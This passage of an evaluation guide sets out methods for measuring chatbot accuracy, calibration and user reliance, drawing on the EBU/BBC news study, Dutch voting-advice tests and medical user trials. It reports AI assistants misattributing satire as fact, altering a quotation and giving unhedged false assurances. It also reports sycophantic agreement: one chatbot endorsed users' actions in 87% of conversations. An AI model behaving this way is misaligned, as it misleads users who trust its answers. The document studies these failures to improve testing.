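3. Look for evidence about each claim in a source chosen beforehand, such as the official guidance.
4. Mark the claim as supported, contradicted or impossible to settle.
5. Divide the number of supported claims by the total.

Min and colleagues made this approach popular with *FActScore* (2023), which checked model-written biographies against Wikipedia.

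An answer about giving a house to a sister might make four claims: the gift generally counts as a disposal at market value, any tax falls on the giver, relief may apply if the house was the giver's main home, and the giver has 30 days to report and pay. The first three claims are right. The fourth is out of date because the time limit is now 60 days, so the answer scores 75%.

An answer that omitted a time limit would score 100%, even though the giver might miss the deadline as a result. The assessor therefore needs a second list, of the facts that a good answer must include, and should report the share that the answer included. GDS's strict rule partly addresses this problem by penalising omissions.

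Many people can also receive an error even when a system scores highly per claim. If 98% of claims are right and errors occur independently, an answer with 20 claims has a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of containing no errors. About one reader in three therefore gets at least one false statement, though the developer can truthfully advertise 98% accuracy. Assessors should publish both the share of claims that are right and the share of answers that contain an error. They should also rate the importance of each false claim, because a wrong deadline matters far more than a misspelt form name. Software now does much of this assessment and adds errors of its own.

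### Whether the source supports the sentence

Many systems attach links to their answers, and people tend to treat a link as proof. To check a link, the assessor opens the page, finds the relevant passage and decides whether it supports the sentence fully, partly or not at all. Two useful measures are the share of links that support their sentences and the share of claims that have at least one supporting link. A system that links one claim in ten, always correctly, scores 100% on the first measure but only 10% on the second.

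The largest public-interest test of this kind concerned the news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service broadcasters, organised it with the BBC, and 22 broadcasters in 18 countries took part. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" Journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They judged accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had put its own slant on a broadcaster's story.

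They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. For accuracy, a significant problem meant an error that could materially mislead the reader. The table gives the main results, with the first three columns of percentages calculated from the published counts.

| Assistant | Significant inaccuracy | Significant sourcing problem | Significant problem with a quotation (answers with quotations only) | Any significant problem |
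|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 20% | 24% | 11% | 36% |
| Copilot | 18% | 15% | 4% | 37% |
| Gemini | 14% | 72% | 20% | 76% |
| Perplexity | 16% | 15% | 11% | 30% |

Gemini had the fewest serious factual errors and by far the most sourcing problems, so its 76% is not the share of its answers that were false. An answer counted as badly sourced if it gave no direct source, even if everything in it was true. Gemini accounts for 57% of the significant sourcing problems, and without it the overall 45% would drop to about 34%.

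Sourcing problems can still be serious. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented material from a satirical radio segment as fact. It linked to a video from The Telegraph, a British newspaper, that contained none of the information. It also altered a quotation. A reader who trusted the answer would have taken Radio France's joke as a serious claim.

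The journalists rated 50% of the answers completely accurate, and a further 31% had only minor inaccuracies that would not materially mislead anyone. Accuracy was therefore 50% or 81%, depending on whether answers with minor inaccuracies count as accurate. GDS's 90% comes from a strict rule, so the 50% is probably the closer equivalent, although questions about breaking news are harder than questions about settled guidance.

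Answers to harder questions had problems far more often. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of the answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant problem, as did 47% of those about the death toll of the earthquake in Myanmar, compared with 9% of those about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. The assistants did worst when a story was changing or the answer called for interpretation. An honest assessor could therefore get a much higher or lower overall figure by choosing different questions. The study's questions were not chosen to be difficult, and the organisers had to settle them well in advance, which probably excluded some of the fastest-changing stories.

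The results may not fully apply to ordinary users, because each question began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI assistants lifted the blocks for the test. Thirty questions are also a narrow base, even when asked in several languages. The broadcasters were judging how other companies treat their journalism while pressing regulators to act against those companies. Hiding the assistants' names prevented the broadcasters from favouring one of the four, but they could still have judged all four too harshly.

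Project teams rechecked every significant problem that the journalists reported, but the study describes no equivalent check of the answers that the journalists passed. Wrongly reported problems were therefore more likely to be corrected than missed ones, which worked in the assistants' favour.

The assistants had probably improved since the BBC's first study, published in February 2025. In the BBC's part of the later study, 37% of answers had a significant problem, down from 51%. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the questions and product versions had changed.

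These error rates are out of date. OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model during the test, before the study came out. EBU (2025) announced that members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. But Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows the EBU still relying on the 45% figure in July 2026, and no repeat seems to have appeared since. The original study needed 271 journalists, which helps to explain the delay. A new round would be well worth the effort, since the same article cites a survey in which 10% of people used chatbots for news.

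### Asking again in other words

A consistency test shows whether an answer depends on something that should not matter, such as the wording of the question. The assessor writes several versions of each question, has a second person check that they mean the same thing, and asks each in a new conversation. The assessor must also repeat the original wording several times, because many systems vary their answers at random and the assessor could otherwise blame the rewording for a change that would have happened anyway.

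The simplest measure of consistency is the share of questions for which every version gets an equivalent answer. A stricter one is the share for which every version gets a right answer. Suppose a system is 80% accurate on each of five versions. If it fails on the same questions every time, 80% of the questions will get five right answers. If its errors are independent across versions, only 33% will (0.8⁵). Average accuracy is the same in both cases, but in the second, whether a user gets a right answer depends on how or when they ask.

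When a system's answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, so checking for contradictions can reveal errors even without a reliable answer key. Agreement between answers proves much less, because a system can repeat the same mistake. The toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with their study lists excessive sensitivity to wording as a separate fault and counts sycophancy as one form of it.

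However, an answer should change when the facts in the question change. If someone asking about capital gains tax on giving away a house replaces "my sister" with "my wife", the correct answer is usually different, because transfers between spouses who live together generally produce no taxable gain at the time. A good test therefore pairs each rewording that leaves the facts the same with a small change that should alter the answer.

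The Dutch data protection authority's tests of voting advice show what happens when a system does not respond to such changes. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) describes how the authority compared four chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established Dutch voting aids, before the October 2025 general election. According to Al Jazeera's *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025), the authority used 1,500 fictitious voter profiles.

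Dutch News' *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots put one of the same two parties first in more than 56% of cases, with the far-right PVV first in 30% and the green-left GroenLinks-PvdA in 25%. One chatbot put one of these two parties first more than 80% of the time. The watchdog concluded that the chatbots drew right-wing voters to the PVV and left-wing voters to GroenLinks-PvdA, even when a smaller party might have suited them better.

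The 56% measures how concentrated the advice was on two parties, not how often it was wrong. Interpreting it requires knowing how often those parties should have come first, which depends on the profiles. If the profiles had matched 15 parties equally often, two of them should have come first in about 13% of cases. There is also no agreed correct answer on whom to vote for, and the two voting aids, Kieskompas and StemWijzer, can disagree. It would help to know how often they do. If they differed on a fifth of the profiles, a chatbot that differed from one of them on a fifth would be no worse than the other aid by that measure.

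The authority repeated the exercise before the municipal elections of March 2026, with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral. Welingelichte Kringen's *Chatbots die stemadvies geven, negeren lokale partijen, klaagt AP* reports that a local party came first in 1% of the recommendations, although local parties had won 36% of the vote at the previous elections. No plausible set of voters would make 1% the correct rate, though 36% is not correct either, because people vote for reasons other than policy. The authority suspects that the training data contain too little about local parties.

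Security.NL's *AP adviseert opnieuw om AI-chatbots niet te gebruiken voor stemadvies* reports that the chatbots declined to give voting advice in only 7% of requests. The authority thinks chatbots should not recommend parties at all, so by its standard the other 93% of responses were failures, whichever party they named. In the news study, assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, and the toolkit treats refusing a legitimate news question as a fault. Refusals look the same in both cases, so evaluators have to judge them by the intended use.

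The number of people affected may grow. *Don't ask AI for election advice* (University of Amsterdam, 2025) describes a survey in which 17.2% of Dutch people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over.

### Comparing stated confidence with accuracy

A system that is sometimes wrong can still be useful if it warns people when it might be wrong. Calibration is how well a system's stated confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated system states 80% confidence in its answers, about 80% of them are right.

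To test this, the assessor asks for a probability with every answer, then marks the answers as usual. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and oᵢ is 1 if that answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A perfect score is 0, and assigning 50% confidence to every answer gives 0.25.

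For the calibration error, the assessor sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and takes an average weighted by the size of the groups:

calibration error = Σ (n_g / N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

System A, which got 70 of its 100 questions right, could have stated its confidence in any of these ways:

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score |
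|---|---|---|
| 90% for every answer | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 70% for every answer | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% for 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 50% for the other 50, of which 25 are right | 0 | 0.17 |

The system in the top row is overconfident by 20 points. The middle one has no calibration error, but it doesn't help a reader decide which answers to check because it gives them all the same confidence. The bottom one is the most useful, since a reader can rely on half its answers fairly safely and check the rest. Only the Brier score distinguishes the last two systems, so an assessor should report it alongside the calibration error. The calibration error also depends on how the assessor groups the answers, and can be quite wrong when a group contains only a few.

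Abstentions complicate the comparison, because they usually come without a probability. Leaving them out is reasonable as long as the assessor reports how many there were. Otherwise a system could look well calibrated by answering only the easiest questions.

Most chatbots for the public do not give probabilities, so users have to judge from the tone how confident an answer is. When the pensioner asked GOV.UK Chat about repaying a winter fuel payment, its flat "No" conveyed near certainty. An assessor can ask a group of readers to rate how sure an answer sounds, from 0 to 100, and use their average as the stated confidence. This would measure the overconfident tone that the EBU and BBC's toolkit warns about.

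A standing disclaimer does little to help users judge how far to trust a particular answer. GDS tells users to check the official page whatever answer they get, so the warning doesn't help them identify the one answer in ten that needs checking. A disclaimer is still better than no warning. ID.nl reports that only seven of 100 Dutch companies examined by the consumer organisation Consumentenbond warned that their chatbot might make mistakes.

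### When governments test their own chatbots

GDS and its Canadian counterpart have published accuracy figures, and both could tell the public more with the data they already have. The latest Canadian trial reported 96.7% accuracy on 3,222 questions, so about 106 answers fell short. Sorting those answers into false statements, omissions and outdated facts, and then by topic, would take someone a few days. This would be much more informative than a more precise accuracy figure, because it would show whether the errors were harmless or concentrated among, for example, people applying for disability benefits.

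*Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a framework for testing AI across the British public sector, tells teams to record performance targets during planning, including the maximum acceptable error rate. They should test again whenever the model or its data changes, and do more testing where mistakes could affect someone's safety or legal rights. As with NIST's TEVV-Athlon, a department can set itself a generous limit, but publishing the limit before the test would give outsiders time to object.

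Some public chatbots may be far less accurate than those two. Welingelichte Kringen's *Vastgelopen in de chatbot?* mentions research on Dutch municipal chatbots in which only one answer in ten was correct. The article does not name the study or explain how the researchers chose their questions and marked the answers, so the figure is little more than a reason to test these chatbots properly. Older chatbots that match keywords to prepared replies might give wrong answers for different reasons than language models do.

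Another Dutch figure, easily confused with this one, measures whether chatbots were helpful rather than whether their answers were true. In August 2026 the Consumentenbond published a survey of more than 10,000 members of its panel, in which 10.3% said that a chatbot had given them an answer or helped them. A chatbot that clearly but wrongly told someone that no tax was due would probably have counted as helpful.

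On 30 November 2026, the Dutch consumer and data protection regulators published draft guidance for companies and public bodies that use chatbots. Nieuws.nl's *ACM* (2026) reports that the regulators think chatbot service often falls short. Under the draft, chatbots must not give false or misleading information, and organisations should test them regularly. Organisations can't be fined for ignoring the guidance itself, but it draws on existing law. The consultation runs until 11 January 2027. The final version would be considerably more useful if it defined "regularly" and required organisations to publish their test results.

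In 2025 Singapore's IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that it set up, issued a draft *Starter Kit for Safety Testing of LLM-Based Applications*. The kit lists four common risks: hallucination (the confident production of false statements), undesirable content, disclosure of data and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. It covers finished applications and builds on a pilot in which companies that use AI worked with specialist testers. One lesson of the pilot was to examine the steps inside an application as well as its final output.

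Testing an application like GOV.UK Chat means measuring the search and the writing separately. If the search finds the right page for 95% of questions, and the model answers correctly from 95% of those pages, about 90% of the final answers will be right (0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90). An application whose search succeeds 99% of the time and whose model answers incorrectly from one page in 11 would also be right about 90% of the time. The first application's team should divide its effort between the two steps, while the second's should work on the model, its instructions or the final filter rather than the search.

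## Testing how people use the answers

Even when an application finds the right page and answers correctly from it, the user still has to describe the situation, understand the reply and decide whether to act on it. Someone asking GOV.UK Chat about giving a house to a sister might forget to mention that it is a second home, or might read "relief may apply" as "no tax is due". Someone who gets a false assurance might believe it or check it. A user trial can show how often these things happen, which a model test can't because nobody acts on its answers.

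### The Oxford trial of medical advice

In 2024 a team led by the Oxford Internet Institute measured how much of a chatbot's medical accuracy reaches the people who use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, describe the design:

1. Three doctors wrote ten cases, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the right course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance.
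2. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the medical conditions relevant to each case.
3. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and assigned them at random to one of three models or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.
4. Participants worked through up to two cases each. They chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice, which produced 600 responses per group.
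5. The researchers also gave the full text of the cases directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
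| Participant chose the right course of action | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

Chatbot users chose the right course of action about as often as the control group but were less likely to name a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. For example, if a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have.

Accuracy fell partly because people left out facts. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In nine of those 16, the user never mentioned any further symptoms.

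Participants also lost information when they read the replies. About half of them or more left a relevant condition out of their final answer even when a model had named it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were relevant, so participants did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

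The models made mistakes as well. A Reuters report, carried as Newsmax's *Study* (2026), describes two participants given the same case of bleeding on the brain. One mentioned the "worst headache ever" and got the correct advice to go to hospital. The other mentioned a "terrible" headache, and the model recommended lying down in a dark room.

Comparing the models alone with people using them is slightly unfair, since the models alone were given a complete case written by doctors. But patients don't come with a complete case, so accuracy measured on one is a poor guide to the results they will get. The models' scores on medical exam questions were no better a guide. For some conditions, a model scored over 80% on the questions, but fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded.

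With 600 responses per group, the trial could easily have missed a small benefit, such as an improvement of five percentage points in the choice of action. The participants were also not ill. Ethan Goh of Stanford University, quoted in CNA Lifestyle's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, pointed out that people may talk differently about their own health than about an invented case.

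The more obvious objection is that these models are old. OpenAI told the same outlet that it had phased out the model used in the trial and that its newer ones were significantly better at health questions. One of the trial's authors replied in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain.

The newer studies only partly support that reply. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested a product that OpenAI launched in January 2026 and found that it recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies. However, the test used written cases and no human users, and *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the format of such tests affects the failure rate. It is therefore still unclear whether people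 now make better medical decisions with a chatbot. The Oxford team plans a similar study in other countries and languages, but no repeat with current models seems to have appeared.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means following a wrong answer, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. To measure them, an assessor marks each answer as right or wrong and records what the user did with it. Suppose that 200 people ask a chatbot about giving away a house:

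| | User follows the answer | User rejects the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| Answer is wrong | 30 | 10 | 40 |

over-reliance = 30 / 40 = 75%

under-reliance = 40 / 160 = 25%

The users followed 75% of the right answers and 75% of the wrong ones, so they could not tell them apart. A prominent warning might make them sceptical enough to follow only half of each. Ten fewer people would then act on a wrong answer, but 40 more would reject a right one. The warning would be worthwhile only if acting on a wrong answer did more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. It would be better to help people distinguish right answers from wrong ones, perhaps by showing them the relevant passage of official guidance.

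In the simple table, a user who already believed the answer will appear to have followed it. An assessor can avoid this by recording the user's decision before and after seeing the answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 46 dermatology physicians, who each answered 16 questions. The physicians then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that cites medical sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

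The table covers the cases in which following or rejecting CORA's answer could change the result.

| | Physician thought a source supported CORA | Physician thought no source did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: physician gave up the right answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

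Physicians made more good changes and more bad ones when the sources seemed supportive. They were experts who had just examined the sources, so ordinary users would probably find it at least as hard to resist a wrong answer with a convincing link. The figures don't prove that the sources caused the changes, because a physician who already found an answer persuasive may have judged its sources more generously. An assessor could test this by showing the sources to only a random half of the physicians.

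The study also shows that trials measuring over-reliance have to be large. Only 48 of the 736 decisions were cases in which CORA was wrong and the physician had started out right. More accurate systems produce fewer such cases, which makes over-reliance harder to measure even though users may be growing less careful.

### Satisfaction and stated trust

People who ask a chatbot about capital gains tax usually don't know enough to recognise a wrong answer. Someone wrongly told that no tax is due has good reason to rate the chatbot highly until they receive a tax bill. Similarly, annotators in ARIA's field test found violations that the testers had not reported.

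Stated trust also predicts behaviour poorly. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 or another person, or to decide without advice.

Participants rated the chatbot as far more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations. Yet they gave an average of £25.80 to charity after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. These differences were not statistically significant. There is no correct amount to give, so the trial can't show whether the trust was misplaced. But an assessor who had collected only the ratings would probably have expected the chatbot to have much more influence than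 it did.

Agreeing with people may be an easy way to earn good ratings. The chatbot endorsed participants' actions in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Participants also tended to consider an adviser less manipulative when it agreed with them, whether human or chatbot.

A confident tone also strongly affects whether people rely on an answer. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) reproduces figures from an earlier experiment, Rel-A.I., in which 50 people saw only the beginning of an AI system's answer, so they could not have known whether it was right. Participants chose to rely on it 83–90% of the time when the wording was confident and 6–15% of the time when it was hesitant, depending on the subject.

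### Running a user trial

An assessor should recruit people who would use the system. For the house-gift question, that means homeowners thinking about such a gift, including some who rarely use chatbots. *More than Decision Support* (2026) recruited people who were managing a health problem and expected several medical appointments in the coming month, and followed 25 of them through diaries. A group of that size can reveal problems nobody had thought of, but it is too small to show how common they are.

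Participants need a goal, such as deciding whether to go ahead with the gift and what to report to the tax authority. If the assessor gives them a question to copy, the trial won't show which facts they would leave out of their own. The Oxford cases included irrelevant details so that participants had to work out which details mattered.

The assessor then assigns participants at random to the chatbot or to a control group. The control group should use whatever people use now, because a chatbot that is better than no help may still be worse than a good website. A new version of the Oxford trial would need to record what its control group saw, since search engines now often display AI-written answers.

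*What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) explains that random assignment shows the effect of being given a chatbot, but not the effect of any particular kind of conversation. If people who described all their symptoms made better decisions, they may have just known more about medicine. To find out whether fuller descriptions help, the assessor could give half the chatbot users a version that asks about missing symptoms.

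The main result should be a decision that the assessor can mark, such as whether the participant correctly worked out that tax might be due. Participants' opinions are also worth collecting because they help explain why people followed or rejected an answer. The assessor should publish the analysis plan before the trial begins and keep the conversation logs.

Some harm takes time to appear. For example, someone who gives away a house has 60 days to report and pay any tax, so a follow-up after two months would show who had missed the deadline. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial of career advice in which researchers surveyed participants for four days before they used the AI, to get a baseline for each person, and again a month after the programme.

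UK AISI followed up with participants in a trial of 2,302 people, a representative sample of the British public. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) report in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* that 75% of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes later said they had followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked them two weeks after the conversation, and 60% said they had followed the advice even when the problem was severe and the recommendation high-stakes. The advice did not improve their well-being.

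The 75% figure gives a government a strong reason to care about the quality of the advice, which a satisfaction survey straight after the conversation would not have done. It does not measure over-reliance, because much of the advice may have been good. It is also self-reported, and some people may have counted advice to do what they had already planned.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that people felt slightly better while talking to an AI designed to build a relationship with them than to one designed to avoid it. It found no benefit to their emotional or social health after a month.

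### When simulated users can stand in for people

A simulated user is a language model that plays a person talking to the system. Simulated users are cheap, fast and always available. The Oxford team repeated its trial with simulated patients, which chose the right course of action in 57.3% of cases and named a relevant condition in 60.7%. Both figures were well above those for the human participants.

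The simulated patients also varied too little. Each of the 30 combinations of model and case had ten simulated patients, and in 26 of them all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. The simulated patients' success at naming conditions was unrelated to how well people did on the same cases.

Other comparisons have found similar problems. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators and found the simulators too cooperative, which made AI agents look more successful than they were with people. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found that simulated shoppers made agents look worse on hard tasks but better on moderately difficult ones. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so they could hide a product's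 failure to serve those groups.

Simulated users are especially poor at showing how much people rely on an answer. When Wang and Hu gave the Rel-A.I. questions to several models, even the most accurate was off by an average of 22.5 percentage points. It also misjudged how reliance varied between subjects, and assuming that the subject made no difference would have been more accurate. The models were open, some of them small, and newer ones may do better.

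Simulated users are still useful before a trial. They can reveal a conversation that repeats itself without making progress, or a chatbot that never asks for a missing fact. *Proxy-Validated LLM UX Micro-Simulations* (2026) recommends using them to support early design decisions. Before using them to estimate a success rate, an assessor should check that they match real people on the same task. This check requires data from real people, including what they believed at the start. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that simulated people changed their beliefs the way real people did only when the researchers gave them realistic starting views.

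### Cost, time and ethics

User trials can be cheaper than people assume. The Oxford researchers paid participants £2.25 each, about £2,900 for all 1,298, although the doctors, staff and software cost extra. They collected the data in under eight weeks but published the results almost 16 months later. A public body could avoid much of that delay by releasing a short report before the full paper.

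In-person trials take more work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes one that needed ethics board approval and 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. Long follow-ups add delay. AppleInsider's *New Apple health study* (2026) reports that Apple has begun a year-long study of how people trust and use AI health advice. The models will probably have changed before it ends.

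The main ethical limit is that assessors cannot knowingly expose people to dangerous advice, which is why the Oxford trial used invented cases. The alternative is to supervise real cases closely. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study in which physicians watched every conversation. They never had to stop a conversation on the safety grounds set in advance, but they corrected or added to as many as six. The supervision protected the patients, but it means the study can't show what would have happened without it. Google's parent company funded the study, which took place at one hospital and had no comparison group.

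With invented cases, an assessor can plant enough wrong answers to measure over-reliance. Participants should know and accept beforehand that some answers may be wrong, although this will make them more careful than usual. The assessor must tell them afterwards which answers were false, so that nobody leaves the trial believing, for example, that gifts of houses are never taxable.

### The "Reality Check" proposal

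Each of these trials needed its own participants, software and ethical approval. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) proposes permanent testing hubs that would bring together people from universities, industry and civil society. Organisations would submit questions, members of the public would enrol as testers, and independent specialists would run the tests.

The proposal distinguishes first-order effects, such as whether an answer is accurate, from second-order effects, the longer-term consequences of using AI. To study second-order effects, researchers would have hundreds or thousands of people use a system in a protected setting over several days or weeks. They would randomly assign participants to different conditions and record what the participants did as well as what the system wrote. Red-teaming would accompany these field tests.

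A standing hub would remove much of the delay. If GDS changed the model behind GOV.UK Chat, a hub with a panel of homeowners and a set of approved cases could repeat the house-gift trial within weeks. Results from successive versions would also be easier to compare, as long as new participants replaced those who had learned the answers.

*Reality Check* is a position paper and includes no budget or trial. Some of its authors work for organisations that could expect to run such tests. The plan gives industry a place in the hubs but doesn't explain how the hubs would stay independent of the companies whose products they test. The paper also lists changes to the workforce and the economy among the second-order effects, but a few weeks of testing in a protected setting can reveal little about these. The case for the hubs is stronger for narrower questions, such as whether people who use a chatbot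 report a taxable gift on time.

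## Judging failures and calculating the uncertainty

Reviewers have to decide which answers failed before anyone can calculate a failure rate, and they may disagree. Suppose GOV.UK Chat tells a homeowner, "You probably won't owe tax on this gift." One reviewer might call this a false assurance, while another might call it a fair summary with a hedge. The published rate would then depend on which reviewer the assessor hired.

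### Writing and applying the judging rule

An assessor can remove much of this doubt by writing the rule down before anyone reads the answers. A rule for the house-gift question might have four categories:

- False assurance: the answer states or implies that no tax can be due, even if it adds a warning later.
- Omission: the answer contains no false assurance, but it refuses to help or leaves out the general rule that such a gift counts as a disposal at market value.
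- Sound: the answer gives the general rule and no false assurance.
- Undecidable: the annotator cannot tell, and writes down why.

This draft still doesn't settle the "probably" answer. A trial run will usually bring up such cases before they can affect the result:

1. Two annotators apply the draft to 30 answers that will not count, and the assessor rewrites any part they read differently.
2. The assessor fixes the rule. If it has to change later, the annotators judge every answer again.
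3. Software shuffles the answers and hides the name of the system and the kind of test.
4. Two annotators judge each answer without seeing each other's verdicts.
5. A third person, who knows the subject, settles the disputes and checks a random sample of the answers on which the two agreed.

Hiding the kind of test from annotators matters because someone who knows that an answer came from an attack may expect a failure and find one. Checking answers on which annotators agree is easy to skip, but it matters because two annotators who share a misconception, for example about capital gains tax, can agree on a wrong judgement.

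Undecidable answers need a separate category, because annotators will guess if they have to choose between pass and fail. If 300 answers include 18 failures and nine undecidable cases, the assessor can report a failure rate between 6% and 9%. The annotators' written reasons can also point to a fault in the questions, for example if nobody could judge the nine answers because the question didn't say who owned the house.

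### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Annotators who both consider most answers sound will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa measures how far they agree beyond that. Suppose two annotators judge the same 200 answers:

| | B: failure | B: no failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: failure | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| A: no failure | 15 | 150 | 165 |
| Total | 35 | 165 | 200 |

The two judges agree on 170 of the 200 answers (85%), and each calls 17.5% of the answers failures. If they had judged at random in those proportions, both would have said "failure" on 3.1% of the answers (0.175²) and "no failure" on 68.1% (0.825²), for a total chance agreement of about 71.1%.

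kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.85 − 0.711) / (1 − 0.711) ≈ 0.48

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these annotators achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. They both judged 20 answers to be failures and disagreed about another 30. Depending on how the third person settles those 30 disputes, the final failure rate could be from 10% to 25%.

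Kappa also depends on how common failures are. If the annotators had both labelled 85 answers "failure" and another 85 "no failure", and disagreed on the other 30 in the same way as before, they would still have agreed on 85% of answers, but kappa would have been 0.70. Comparing kappas from different tests can therefore mislead. Publishing the four counts lets readers see both how often the annotators agreed and how common failures were.

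### Mistakes and differences of values

A disagreement between annotators comes from a mistake if a document can settle it. If one annotator thinks a giver has 30 days to report a gift and the other thinks it is 60, a third person can look up the limit and correct the verdict. Other disagreements come from a vague rule, and the remedy is to rewrite the rule.

Some disagreements remain after both annotators have read the same rule and know the same facts. The dispute about the man from Bihar in Singapore's 2024 challenge was one example. A majority vote would produce a verdict but hide the reason for the split.

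Suppose 60% of annotators from one community find an answer insulting, and 10% from another do. If each group has the same number of annotators, the average is 35%, which describes neither community. The assessor should report both figures and let the service's operator choose the standard. The operator should then have to defend that choice in public.

When annotators disagree and an assessor can't tell whether the cause is carelessness or a real difference of opinion, the assessor can have them judge some of the same answers again a few weeks later. Annotators who reverse their own verdicts were probably guessing or had an unclear rule. If both sides repeat their verdicts, the disagreement is more likely to be about values.

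### Correcting an automated judge

Many assessors use a language model to apply the judging rule, because two people can read 300 answers in a few days but not 30,000. This automated judge can miss real failures or flag sound answers. Assessors estimate how often it makes each error by having people label a sample of the same answers.

Suppose that a judge catches 90% of failures (its sensitivity), clears 95% of sound answers (its specificity) and flags 10% of all answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

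true rate = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

true rate = (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.85 ≈ 5.9%

Of 1,000 answers, 59 are failures and 941 are sound. The judge correctly flags 53 of the failures but also flags 47 of the sound answers, so almost half of its 100 flags are wrong.

The raw count can also be too low. This judge's two kinds of error cancel out when a third of the answers are failures, so the measured rate is too high below that point and too low above it. A system that fails 60% of the time would get a measured rate of 56%. The measured gap between that system and one with a true rate of 5.9% would be 46 points instead of 54.

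The corrected figure is uncertain because the judge's error rates are estimates. Lee and colleagues give an interval that covers this uncertainty as well as the usual sampling error. In one of their examples, the judge recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. Narrowing the interval to less than ten percentage points takes about 200 human-labelled answers, no matter how many more the judge marks.

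A newer method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the failure rate that people found in their sample. It then adjusts this rate according to how the judge's verdicts on the sample compare with its verdicts on everything else:

estimate = human rate in sample + weight × (judge's rate elsewhere − judge's rate in sample)

If people found failures in 6% of the sample, and the judge flagged 12% of the sample but only 10% of the other answers, the sample probably had a slightly higher failure rate than average. With a weight of 0.5, the method subtracts half of that two-point difference, which lowers the estimate to 5%. The method sets the weight from the data and gives a useless judge a weight close to zero.

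The table compares the approximate 95% margins of error when the judge in the example above marks 1,000 answers and people label another 200, chosen at random.

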